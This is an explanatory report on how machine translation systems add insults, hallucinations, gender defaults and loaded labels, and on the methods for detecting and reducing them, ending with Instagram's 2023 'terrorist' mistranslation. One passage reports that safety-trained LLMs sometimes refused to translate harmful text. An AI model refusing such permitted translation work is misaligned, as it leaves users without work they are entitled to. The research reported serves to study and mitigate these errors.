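Added toxicity was most common on the axis of nonsense words, such as "blicket" and "coodle", where it appeared in 3.0% of translations, followed by sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%), and ability (0.4%). The result for nonsense words fits Facebook's explanation of the obscenity for Xi Jinping, since in both cases a system had to produce something for a word it didn't know. The nonsense word "doff" was translated as an insult especially often. The researchers point out that it resembles "dof", South African slang for "stupid". A smaller version of the system didn't show this effect, so the larger one may have been treating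 "doff" as misspelt slang.

In other cases the system conveyed the word's basic meaning but used a much harsher term, such as a slur for "queer" in Spanish and Catalan. Overall, 75.6% of the offensive words corresponded to the descriptor in the English sentence, 17.4% to a word in the template and 7.0% to the noun. Templates that express hate, such as "I hate …", produced the most flags, but those that express love also produced more than neutral ones.

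The study helps identify words that cause trouble, but its percentages do not show how often users receive an insult. Each descriptor appears in about 780 sentences, so a single mistranslated word can add hundreds of cases to the count. "Queer" alone accounted for 374 mistranslations in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan. People rarely write "barrel-chested", one of the descriptors that most often led to insults, but in HolisticBias it counts as much as "gay". The sentences are also short, reflect American English, and lack context that might clarify a word's meaning.

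### When most alarms are false

Native speakers checked every flagged translation in eight of the languages. They did the same for FLORES-200, a much smaller set of formal sentences that the same system had translated.

| Target language | Templates: flagged | Templates: confirmed | FLORES-200: flagged | FLORES-200: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 23 | 4 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 2 | 0 |
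| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 9 | 0 |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0 | 0 |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the flags on template sentences, 94% were correct, compared with only 5 of 37 (14%) on formal sentences. The word lists and translation system were the same for both. The main difference was that real insults were far rarer in the formal text, while harmless uses of listed words still occurred.

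The effect follows from simple arithmetic. If p is the share of translations that contain an added insult, r the share of those that the list catches, and f the share of harmless translations that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

*No Language Left Behind* reports a test of two rules for flagging toxic comments, using web comments translated into French. A rule that requires one listed term caught 63.6% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others. A stricter rule that requires two terms caught 14.2% and wrongly flagged 0.6%.

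| Rule | Insults caught | Insults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listed term | 64 | 36 | 6,693 | 0.9% |
| Two listed terms | 14 | 86 | 599 | 2.3% |

With the one-term rule, a reviewer would have to read about a hundred flagged translations to find one insult. Web comments contain more rough language than most text, and this test did not exclude comments whose English source also had a listed term, so the real number of false alarms should be lower. But even if the list wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless translations, it would produce about 500 false alarms for 64 insults.

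Many false alarms come from words that also have an innocent meaning. The English "prick" is an insult, but it can also mean to pierce with a needle. Lists that include body parts are bound to flag some medical text. Names also trigger false alarms, because the software converts all text to lower case before comparing it with the list. In a later test, the Spanish list flagged "vegas", and the Catalan list flagged "Pet" because "pet" means "fart" in Catalan.

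The lists also miss insults made of ordinary words. "Burro", Spanish for "donkey", is an insult when applied to a person, but the list does not include it. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) reports that implicit or context-dependent toxicity remains hard to detect. Lists can miss threats too. A list of swear words and slurs would probably have caught the obscenity that replaced Xi Jinping's name, but not "hurt them", Facebook's mistranslation of a morning greeting.

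Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers check 255 to 280 unflagged translations in each of the eight languages for missed forms of listed words, such as a plural that the list lacked. The speakers found misses in at most 2.9% of the translations in any language. They were told to ignore anything else they found offensive, so the figure does not include insults that are missing from the lists entirely.

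### Tracing an insult back to the source

A word list can't distinguish a mistranslated insult from an invented one. To do that, the same study measured source contribution with ALTI+, a method that traces each output word back through the network:

1. For each layer of the network, the method estimates how much each incoming list of numbers contributes to each outgoing one, as shares that add up to 1.
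2. It chains these shares together across the layers, back to the pieces of the source and the pieces of the translation already written.
3. It adds up the shares that belong to the source. The remainder belongs to the words already written.
4. It takes the source piece with the largest share as the counterpart of the output word.

If r_{t,s} is the share of source piece s in the output piece at position t, the source contribution is

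$$C_t = \sum_{s} r_{t,s}$$

In a simplified decoder, the last layer might get 30% of its input directly from the encoded source and 70% from the layer below, which gets 20% of its input from the source. The source contribution is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, and the other 0.56 comes from the words already written.

*No Language Left Behind* gives four real examples of translation into English.

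| Source language | Word in the translation | What the source had | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | A vulgar word after "pain in the" | Nothing corresponding | 0.20 |
| Wolof | "idiots" | Nothing corresponding | 0.35 |
| Northern Kurdish | "penis" | "claw" | 0.68 |
| German | "Nazis" | "Nazis" | 0.77 |

In the Quechua example, the system simply completed a common English expression it had already begun. In the Kurdish example, it did use the source but got the word wrong. A high source contribution therefore doesn't mean a translation is correct.

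Costa-jussà and colleagues treated values below 40% as a sign of hallucination. Among words that corresponded to a descriptor, 54.4% of the offensive ones fell below this limit, compared with 45.2% of the others, so a low value is weak evidence about any one word. The other 45.6% of the offensive words were above the limit, which suggests that mistranslation, as well as hallucination, is a major cause of added toxicity.

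The study reports a significant link between source contribution and toxicity in 84% of the languages. The test behind this figure shows only whether the median source contribution differs between offensive and other translations, not which is lower. Another test found that low values were more common among offensive translations in 59% of the languages. The differences are also small, with source contribution averaging 40.1% for offensive words and 40.7% for others. In a collection this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The researchers write that hallucination "may play some small role".

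They got a slightly stronger signal by also checking how stable a translation was. They compared the translations of one descriptor in the same template with all 30 nouns, and measured the variety with a quantity called Gini impurity:

$$G = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$$

Here q_i is the share of the 30 sentences that use translation i. If "gangly" becomes the same word every time, G is 0. If it becomes 30 different words, G is 1 − 30 × (1/30)², or about 0.97. Translations with a G above 0.9 and a source contribution below 40% were offensive 0.60% of the time, twice the average of 0.30%. They made up 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the offensive ones. This pattern helps explain the problem, but a filter based on it would miss more than three quarters of the offensive translations.

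### Hallucination rates across languages

In the earlier German–English study, translators confirmed about one hallucination per 4,400 clean sentences. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, found far higher rates in languages with little training text. They tested M2M-100, a family of systems that translate between 100 languages and were trained on 7.5 billion web-crawled sentences, and SMaLL100, a small system trained to imitate the largest member of that family. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, and the main experiment covered translation into and out of English for 32 languages.

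Researchers identified translations unrelated to the source by their very low source contribution, then discarded any that other quality measures rated well. To find repetitive text, they counted how often the most frequent four-word sequence appeared in the source and in the translation. They flagged a poor translation if its count exceeded the source's by at least two.

| System | Parameters | Low-resource average | Low-resource median | Medium-resource average | High-resource average |
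|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 small | 418 million | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M-100 medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M-100 large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The averages for low-resource languages are much higher than the medians because a few language pairs did extremely badly. Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination* lists pairs with hallucination rates of more than 10%, including English to Pashto, Tamil to English, and English to and from both Azerbaijani and Welsh. Translation between two languages other than English could be worse. The medium-sized system hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu, pairs with little or no training text of their own.

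Hallucination depends on more than a system's size. SMaLL100, the smallest of the four systems, hallucinated much less than the others in low-resource languages. Its training data had roughly equal amounts of text for each language pair, and its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the shallower decoder makes it rely more on the encoded source. But its translations were not necessarily better, because a system can stay close to the source and still translate it badly.

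Medical sentences didn't consistently produce more hallucinations than Wikipedia text. Subjects missing from the training data had a large effect in Wang and Sennrich's experiment, but M2M-100 was trained on a broad range of web text, so fewer subjects were missing.

The researchers then searched the hallucinations for terms on Meta's word lists. Offensive hallucinations occurred mostly in translations from English into low-resource languages. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained a listed term. That figure is rough because Costa-jussà and colleagues had excluded Tamil, among other languages, over problems with separating words.

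The offensive sentences were often nearly identical, and different systems produced them for several unrelated sources. This resembles the experiment in which Raunak and colleagues attached one sentence about a football player to a thousand different sources. Guerreiro and colleagues searched the web-crawled corpora behind the training data and found translations that exactly matched the offensive hallucinations. This directly supports the usual explanation, contaminated training data, for these outputs. SMaLL100 also repeated some of its teacher's offensive sentences word for word.

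Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether a second system could correct hallucinated translations. Other models in the M2M-100 family often failed to correct translations unrelated to the source text, probably because they were trained on the same data. A system from No Language Left Behind usually did much better. ChatGPT also improved the translations and almost never produced repetitive text.

### Removing unbalanced training pairs

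The filter proposed in *No Language Left Behind* counts the listed terms on both sides of each training pair and discards the pair if the difference is above a chosen limit. It therefore keeps pairs with an insult on both sides.

Meta's researchers had good reason to expect unbalanced pairs. They found that film subtitles contained more listed terms than most other sources in several languages. Many pairs in a sample of the suspicious ones were not proper translations of each other. Usually one side left out the offensive term, and sometimes it toned the term down considerably.

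A test of filtering the training data gave mixed results. The number of offensive terms fell from 33 to 22 in English-to-Samoan translations but only from 138 to 136 in English-to-Twi, and it rose from 14 to 22 in English-to-Venetian. The filter removed a sentence pair only if one side had at least two more offensive terms than the other, which avoids many false alarms but leaves in pairs with a single unmatched insult. In some cases the training data also shrank by about half or more, probably in part because of other filters in the same procedure.

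Costa-jussà and colleagues isolated the effect better by training four systems, each with a different filter, for each of eight languages. These are the totals across all eight languages.

| Pairs removed from training | Flagged translations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,080 | – |
| Difference of two or more listed terms | 14,007 | −18% |
| Any difference in listed terms | 1,853 | −89% |
| Any listed term on either side | 1,304 | −92% |

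In this experiment, unlike in the corpus audits, the researchers changed the training pairs, and the offensive output changed with them. The stricter filter had almost no effect on general translation quality in most languages. French was an exception. Its unfiltered system scored much worse than the others, so something else may have gone wrong in training. Without French, the reduction in offensive output is still 91%.

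The result is strong evidence that training pairs with an insult on only one side cause much of the added toxicity in these systems. But the researchers used the same lists to filter the data and to count the insults. A system trained on the filtered data might sometimes use an unlisted insult instead, which the count would miss.

Removing every pair with a listed term brings little further benefit, and a system that has never seen a swear word in training will have difficulty translating one.

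### Correcting the translation while the system writes it

Filtering works only if developers retrain the system, which is expensive for a large one. García Gilabert and colleagues therefore designed ReSeTOX, which intervenes while an existing system translates. At each step, a detector checks the partial translation. If it finds toxicity, ReSeTOX slightly changes the stored numbers that the decoder uses to weigh the words already written, then rescores the possible next pieces.

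The size and direction of the change depend on a penalty with two parts:

$$L = \alpha L_m + (1-\alpha) L_f$$

L_m is high when the decoder gives a high probability to words that the detector classifies as toxic. L_f is high when the new probabilities differ greatly from the original ones, so it discourages changes that would spoil the translation. α sets the balance between them, and the researchers gave L_f a weight of 0.8.

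For the sentence "I have a friend who is a stinky guy", the original system chose a French swear word instead of "puant" ("stinky"). In an example with made-up numbers, the decoder gives the swear word a probability of 0.6 and "puant" 0.4, and the detector rates their toxicity as 1 and 0. L_m is then 0.91. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7, L_m would be 0.61. The method adjusts the stored numbers one step in the direction that reduces the total penalty.

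ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages on the template sentences that had produced insults. Translation quality, measured by BLEU, stayed at 99.5% of its original level on the formal FLORES-200 sentences, whose translations hardly ever contain added insults and so rarely need correction. The template sentences give a better indication of how the method affects the translations it changes. In six languages, a measure of similarity in meaning between these sentences and their translations stayed at about 95%.

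The corrections varied in accuracy. "Stinky" was translated correctly, but "dreadlocked grandfathers" became "daring grandfathers" in Spanish, and "a shaggy veteran" became just "a veteran" in Catalan. Deleting listed words would be worse because it leaves fragments such as the Spanish for "Hello I am a grandfather without". In a comparison of 200 Spanish translations, native speakers preferred ReSeTOX to the original system for accuracy and lower toxicity.

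ReSeTOX worked better on insults to which the source sentence contributed little, especially in low-resource languages. García Gilabert and colleagues conclude that it works better against hallucinated insults than against mistranslations learned from faulty training pairs, for which filtering is better. False alarms can also damage a correct translation. In a French sentence about *Homo erectus*, ReSeTOX removed the explanation that the name means "upright man", probably because the list contains "homo" as a slur.

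### Barring the word and translating again

Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2024), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, proposed a simpler method, MinTox:

1. Translate the sentence in the usual way.
2. Look for listed terms in the translation. If there are none, keep it.
3. If there are some, look for listed terms in the source. If the source has any, keep the translation.
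4. Otherwise, bar the offensive words found in the translation, including versions with different capital letters.
5. Run beam search again, discarding every partial translation that contains a barred word.

MinTox and ReSeTOX have been compared on the same system, with averages over 144 target languages.

| Method | Templates: added toxicity | FLORES-200: added toxicity | FLORES-200: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
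| None | 0.407% | 0.592% | 17.96 |
| ReSeTOX | 0.232% | 0.585% | 16.59 |
| MinTox | 0.030% | 0.033% | 17.29 |

On the templates, MinTox removed about 93% of the flagged toxicity and ReSeTOX removed 43%. MinTox also preserved more of the translation quality. But many of the FLORES-200 flags are probably false alarms, judging by the hand checks of the larger system, so MinTox may have removed some correct words there.

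Because MinTox tests its output with the same list that it uses to bar words, hand checks are especially useful. A native speaker examined translations from English speech into Spanish that had contained 826 confirmed insults. After MinTox, 59 listed insults remained, along with 17 that were not on the list, 16 of which used the word "burro". MinTox therefore reduced insults by about 91%, close to the 93% obtained by counting only listed insults.

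Removing an insult doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In a Catalan example from Costa-jussà and colleagues, "a plump father" was translated as "a stupid father", which MinTox changed to "a robust father". For "a hearing-impaired girl", it replaced an obscenity with "a girl of the herring". For "a hunky grandma", it replaced "idiot" with the Catalan equivalent of "burro", which was missing from the list of toxic words.

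MinTox can also miss a listed word that can be split into pieces in more than one way. It barred the Catalan "porqueria" ("crap") as por, quer and ia, but the system could still write it as por, qu and eria. This word accounted for 18 of the 21 confirmed insults that remained in Catalan. The researchers suggest barring every possible way of splitting a word, or repeating the procedure until no listed term remains.

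MinTox removed about 87% of the flagged toxicity from text translations of the spoken templates, but only about half from spoken translations. It controls only the written translation, and the later steps that turn this text into sound can introduce errors. The speech recognition software used to check the spoken output can also wrongly transcribe a harmless phrase as an insult.

### Classifiers in place of word lists

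The systems from No Language Left Behind are still in use, partly for training smaller ones. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used two of them as teachers for models small enough to run on laptops and phones. SMaLL100 copied offensive sentences from its teacher, so developers who train models this way have good reason to check the teacher's output first.

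Meta has moved from word lists to classifiers for detecting toxicity. *Omnilingual MT* introduces OmniTOX, which turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and feeds them to a small neural network trained to estimate toxicity. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages, so the classifier can be applied to languages for which it has no labelled examples. It can also, in principle, recognise an insult made of individually harmless words.

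OmniTOX scores a toxic sentence higher than a harmless one in the same language about 86% of the time on average, compared with 80% for its predecessor, MuTox. Guessing would give 50%, and results for individual languages range from 66% to 97%. The researchers could test only 30 languages, so its accuracy in the other 1,570 or so is unknown. English and Spanish make up about 40% of the training examples, which may bias OmniTOX towards Western ideas of what is offensive.

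The new rule for flagging translations compares the scores of source and target:

$$\Delta = (z_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{target}}) - (z_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{source}})$$

Here z is the classifier's raw score for a sentence, and μ is the average score of harmless sentences in that language. Subtracting μ corrects for languages in which the classifier gives high scores to everything. Suppose harmless English sentences average −5 and harmless Samoan ones −3. If an English source scores −5.2 and its Samoan translation −1.0, then Δ is 2.0 − (−0.2), or 2.2. The software flags a translation if Δ exceeds a limit set for that language pair and the estimated probability that the translation is toxic is above 20%. In this example the probability is 27%, so the software flags the translation if the limit is below 2.2.

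With this rule, the researchers tested four systems on harmless sentences in 207 languages.

| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (No Language Left Behind) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 (an LLM from Google) | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB (Meta, 2026) | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA (Meta, 2026) | 0.52% | 0.06% |

*Omnilingual MT* concludes that none of the systems adds a meaningful amount of toxicity. The low rates are encouraging but not comparable with the earlier ones, because both the detector and the sentences are different. The paper acknowledges that its test sentences may be poorly suited to provoking insults. The limit for Δ alone would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless translations. The 20% condition removes many of these flags, but most of those that remain could still be false alarms. Rates were higher for translation into English, whereas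 M2M-100 produced offensive hallucinations mainly when translating out of English. This may be because the classifier recognises toxicity more readily in English, the language with the most training examples.

Another approach is to translate text into English and then apply an English classifier. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that the translation step can add or hide toxic content. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that LLMs with safety training sometimes declined to translate harmful text, and that further training on translation made refusals less common.

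As translation systems improve, researchers also have fewer real errors to test their detectors on. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) describes a collection of English–German translations with serious errors, which the researchers created by having GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, alter correct translations. LLMs rarely produce openly toxic errors, so the researchers had GPT-4o insert slurs, offensive adjectives and dangerous instructions. A detector that finds these may still miss the errors that translation systems make on their own, such as a nonsense word translated as slang or a threat made of ordinary words.

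## Added gender, group labels and place names, 2017 to 2026

Word lists and toxicity classifiers can't catch a translation that turns a doctor of unstated sex into a man, or one that gives an island the name used by only one of the countries claiming it, because neither translation contains an offensive word. In both cases the source text didn't specify a detail, and the system added whichever one its training made most likely. A single wrong guess is an ordinary error, but researchers speak of bias when guesses about the same group of people consistently lean the same way.

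### How a 60% majority becomes 100%

The Turkish pronoun "o", like the Finnish "hän", has no gender, so "O bir doktor" can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". Google Translate used to give only "He is a doctor", and it translated the matching sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". The Google engineer Johnson acknowledged this in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (2020).

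Suppose that 60% of the English translations of the doctor sentence in the training text have "he" and 40% have "she". Training pushes the decoder's probabilities towards these shares, so "he" ends up with a probability of about 0.6. But the service shows only the most probable translation:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; p(y \mid x)$$

Since 0.6 is more than 0.4, every user gets "he". The result would be the same if the training text were split 51 to 49. Removing prejudiced sentences from the data would not prevent this, because every user would still get whichever pronoun was more common in the remaining text.

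A system could instead pick a pronoun at random in proportion to its probability. The table compares the two rules for 100 sentences about real doctors, 60 of whom are men.

| Rule | Men called "she" | Women called "he" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier pronoun | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Random, 60% "he" | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Always choosing "he" produces fewer errors than the random rule, but all of them concern women. A developer who looks only at the total number of errors has no reason to change this. The random rule spreads errors evenly, but it can translate the same sentence differently each time.

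### Occupations in Google Translate

By 2017 small studies had found that online services made nurses female and programmers male. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, measured the pattern on a larger scale. They put 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into sentences like the Turkish one, in 12 languages including Finnish, Japanese and Swahili. In April 2018 they translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns.

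Male pronouns appeared in 58.9% of the translations, female ones in 11.8% and neutral ones in 15.9%. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. Male pronouns outnumbered female ones five to one, although women held 41.3% of the jobs, according to the bureau. The right-hand column below excludes neutral and missing pronouns.

| Job category | Women among US workers | Female share of gendered pronouns |
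|---|---|---|
| Life, physical and social science | 47.4% | 7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 25.5% | 6% |
| Law | 52.8% | 14% |
| Education and libraries | 73.0% | 31% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 75.0% | 30% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 12% |

The science figures fit the arithmetic above, with a small male majority growing into a huge one. The healthcare figures don't fit, because exaggerating the real female majority would have turned nearly all of these workers into "she". In construction, the translations used "she" more often than women's share of the jobs would suggest. Part of the explanation may be that each job title counts once, regardless of how many people hold it, so a category full of nurses can still consist mostly of titles that men hold. The system also learned from text rather than employment statistics, and English writers long used "he" for anyone whose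 sex they didn't know.

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, translated Hungarian sentences about occupations with Google Translate. They compared the pronouns in the translations with employment figures from the source and target countries, and with a Hungarian survey of which jobs people regard as masculine or feminine. The translations were closer to the survey than to the employment figures. They were biased against both sexes, but much more often against women. Adding an adjective to the job title had less effect than the job title itself.

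In Prates and colleagues' test, the gender in the English translations also varied with the source language. Female pronouns appeared in about 34% of translations from Finnish and Hungarian, under 4% of those from Malay and almost none from Japanese. The Japanese sentences began with the words for "that person", which English can express without gender, yet 67% of the translations were male. The Hungarian source, however, sometimes specified a woman. The paper's example of a nurse, "ápolónő", ends in the Hungarian word for "woman", so "she's a nurse" is the correct translation.

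### When the source does give the gender

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test in which nearly every sentence contains a clue to a person's gender, which makes a wrong guess harder to excuse. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" identifies the doctor as a woman. A Spanish translation has to give both people a gender, and the systems typically made the doctor male ("el doctor") and the nurse female ("la enfermera"). The doctor's gender is a mistranslation, while the nurse's is an addition, since the English doesn't specify it.

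WinoMT has 3,888 English sentences, split almost evenly between men and women and between stereotypical and non-stereotypical jobs. The person's gender is unspecified in 240 of them. Stanovsky and colleagues translated the sentences into eight languages with four commercial services, and into French and German with two research systems. Software then located each translated job title and determined its gender from the grammar. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with the software 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time.

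Besides accuracy, the researchers calculated two gaps:

$$\Delta_G = F_1(\text{men}) - F_1(\text{women}) \qquad\qquad \Delta_S = F_1(\text{stereotypical}) - F_1(\text{non-stereotypical})$$

F₁ is a score out of 100 that combines two shares. For women, these are the share of women for whom the system used feminine forms and the share of its feminine forms that referred to women. A large Δ_G means that the system favours masculine forms whatever the job, and a large Δ_S means that it follows stereotypes about jobs. Some of the results follow.

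| System and target language | Accuracy | Δ_G | Δ_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Google, Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 11.4 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

A system that translated everyone as masculine would score 47%, because 1,826 of the 3,888 expected answers are masculine. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations scored at that level. Microsoft's German translations were the most accurate, and were equally accurate for men and women overall, but they were much less accurate for female doctors and male receptionists than for male doctors and female receptionists. A developer could therefore remove the masculine default without removing the stereotypes.

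The Russian score is below 47%, which may be partly because of the measuring software. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), which applies WinoMT to newer systems, reports that its grammar software labelled Russian masculine forms "neutral" because they are often used for both sexes. Even a perfect translator would also lose points where a language has no feminine form for a job, as with the French "soldat" ("soldier").

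Stanovsky and colleagues then put "pretty" before every woman's job title and "handsome" before every man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. One English sentence referred to a baker as "she". The Spanish translation first had "el panadero", a male baker, followed by "ella" ("she"). When "pretty" was added, the translation changed to "la panadera bonita", which has the correct gender.

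An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the word "doctor" alone makes the masculine Spanish form 19 times as likely as the feminine one. The pronoun "her" favours the feminine form, but only by a factor of 10, because the network may link it to the nurse instead of the doctor. The masculine form is still more likely, by 1.9 to 1. If "pretty" favours the feminine form by a further factor of 3, the feminine form becomes more likely, by about 1.6 to 1, because the stereotype attached to "pretty" helps offset the one attached to "doctor". The researchers admit that this is no use as a remedy, because someone would have to work out each person's gender before adding the adjective.

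### Two translations in place of one

Google's first remedy, introduced in December 2018, was to show both feminine and masculine translations for some queries. Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, wrote that the service had always given only one translation, even where both forms were possible, and had repeated existing biases as a result. According to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, the change covered single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English.

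For Turkish, the service had to recognise that a sentence was gender-neutral and then generate a translation for each gender. The two translations sometimes differed in more than gender. If one read "He is a doctor" and the other "She is a physician", a user might think that the Turkish distinguished between them. When Google tried the method on other languages, these differences prevented it from showing both forms for more than 40% of queries, according to The Next Web's *Google introduces improved AI to address gender bias in Translate*.

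In April 2020 Google introduced a different method for English to Spanish and for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian to English. The system translates the sentence once and then rewrites the result in the other gender, keeping the rest of the wording the same. VentureBeat's *Google debuts AI in Google Translate that addresses gender bias* reports that the new method needs no separate detector for neutral sentences, which had required a lot of training data. This makes it easier to extend to more languages.

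Offering both forms works best for one short sentence about one person. A text with three people of unspecified gender has eight possible versions, which is too many for a reader to choose from. Live subtitles and automatically translated posts usually have room for only one version. The method is also little help with the doctor in WinoMT, because the English sentence shows that she is a woman and only the feminine translation is correct.

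### Gender in newer systems

Larger and newer systems still show both faults. The test sentences in *Translate With Care* (2025) mention a man and a woman and then describe one of them. Google Translate's output included "Groom and bride went to a concert; he loves jazz music". If the original didn't specify which of the two loves jazz, "he" adds a gender and also identifies the person as the groom. In another output, "Carl is a programmer and Susan is a musician. He writes code", the pronoun can reasonably be inferred from the first sentence.

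*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) used pairs of sentences to test whether encoder-decoder systems respond to a change of gender in the source. When a sentence combined a stereotypically male job with a feminine cue such as "she", the systems often kept the masculine form. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) extended the test to LLMs and added a measure of which gender they use by default. The LLMs generally handled gender no better than the encoder-decoder systems, but further training to follow instructions made them use context more and reduced their bias toward masculine forms.

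The target language affects what a system has to add. Basque has no grammatical gender, and in Prates and colleagues' test it was the only language whose English translations had more neutral pronouns than male ones. Spanish and French job titles usually need a gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested several LLMs and translation systems, both open and commercial, on Basque sentences about occupations and found a systematic preference for masculine forms in the Spanish and French translations. In the other direction, some models translated sentences about men into Basque slightly better than sentences about women, although Basque doesn't mark the difference.

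*ConGA* (2026) found a similar masculine default in LLM translations from English into Italian, and warns that biased output may enter later training data and increase the imbalance. By the earlier arithmetic, if the training text has 60% "he" and a quarter of the next generation's text is machine output that calls everyone "he", the share rises to 0.75 × 60% + 25%, or 70%. After another round it is 77.5%. A quarter may be far too high for English, but machine translations are common enough on the web in smaller languages to make the concern realistic.

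Test scores also say little about sentences that are truly ambiguous. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* points out that a single correct answer can't describe what a system should do with them. One alternative is to look at the probabilities behind the output. For two options, uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -\,p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A system that gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4 has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the uncertainty is 0.14 bits. A good system would have high uncertainty for "O bir doktor" and low uncertainty when the sentence contains "her". The first system's probabilities reflect that the doctor's gender is unspecified, but this information is lost when the service prints only "he".

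### "Terrorist" in Palestinian profiles

In October 2023, shortly after Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began, Instagram's translation function added the word "terrorist" to the profiles of some users who described themselves as Palestinian. Six years earlier, a translation by Facebook, which Meta also owns, had led to the arrest of a Palestinian worker.

A TikTok user who posted as ytkingkhan recorded the error. He wasn't Palestinian himself, but an unnamed Palestinian friend had told him about it and he wanted to test it. 404 Media and others described what he entered:

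| Profile text | Result of "See translation" |
|---|---|
| "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God" | "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom" |
| The Arabic phrase alone | "Thank God" |
| The first text again, after he had posted about the error | "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah" |

In a later video he said that the error had been visible for at least three hours, according to BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. After the correction, the profile translated as "Thank God", according to Arab News's *Instagram issue apology for labeling some Palestinian user-profiles as ‘terrorist’* (2023).

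Meta apologised and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations in some of our products". Six days later it still had not said what the problem was. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* noted that people had begun to suspect a disgruntled employee or state interference, though nobody offered evidence for either.

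Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, thought the training data was a more likely cause. The web contains years of posts that call Palestinians terrorists, and a system that considers many words together could have learned the association. Nicholas said it would not "pull that association out of thin air". Bhatia added that companies have little text in some Arabic dialects, so a few sources can shape how a system represents speakers of those dialects. Both stressed that they could not be certain, because they didn't know which model Instagram used or whether the association came from English text, Arabic text or something else. The best remedy would depend on these details.

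The tests are consistent with their explanation. The system translated the Arabic phrase correctly when it stood alone, and the error appeared only when "Palestinian" and the flag were present. The profile was also unusual input for translation into English, because its main word was already English. With such input, a decoder may continue "Palestinian" with a noun that often followed it in the training text. Most of the first output matches nothing in the profile, so the system invented a sentence around one word that was there.

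The wording of that sentence is a reason to doubt sabotage. People who call Palestinians terrorists seldom add that they are fighting for their freedom, so a person planting an insult would probably not have joined these phrases from opposite sides of the argument. A network can easily join them if both are frequent in its training text. News reports alone could have supplied both phrases, so the training text need not have been hateful.

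The reports include no test of the same phrase with "Jordanian" or "Israeli" and the matching flag. Such a test would have shown whether the system added sentences about fighting for any nationality from the region or only for Palestinians. Outsiders could no longer run it after Meta's correction.

Two months later, the office of US Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted both translations in a letter to Meta, as part of a longer complaint about the suppression of Palestinian content. The Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024) wrote again in March, saying that Meta's reply had provided none of the information needed to understand how it treated such content. Her office now asked about removed posts, appeals and moderation thresholds, but not about the cause of the translation error.

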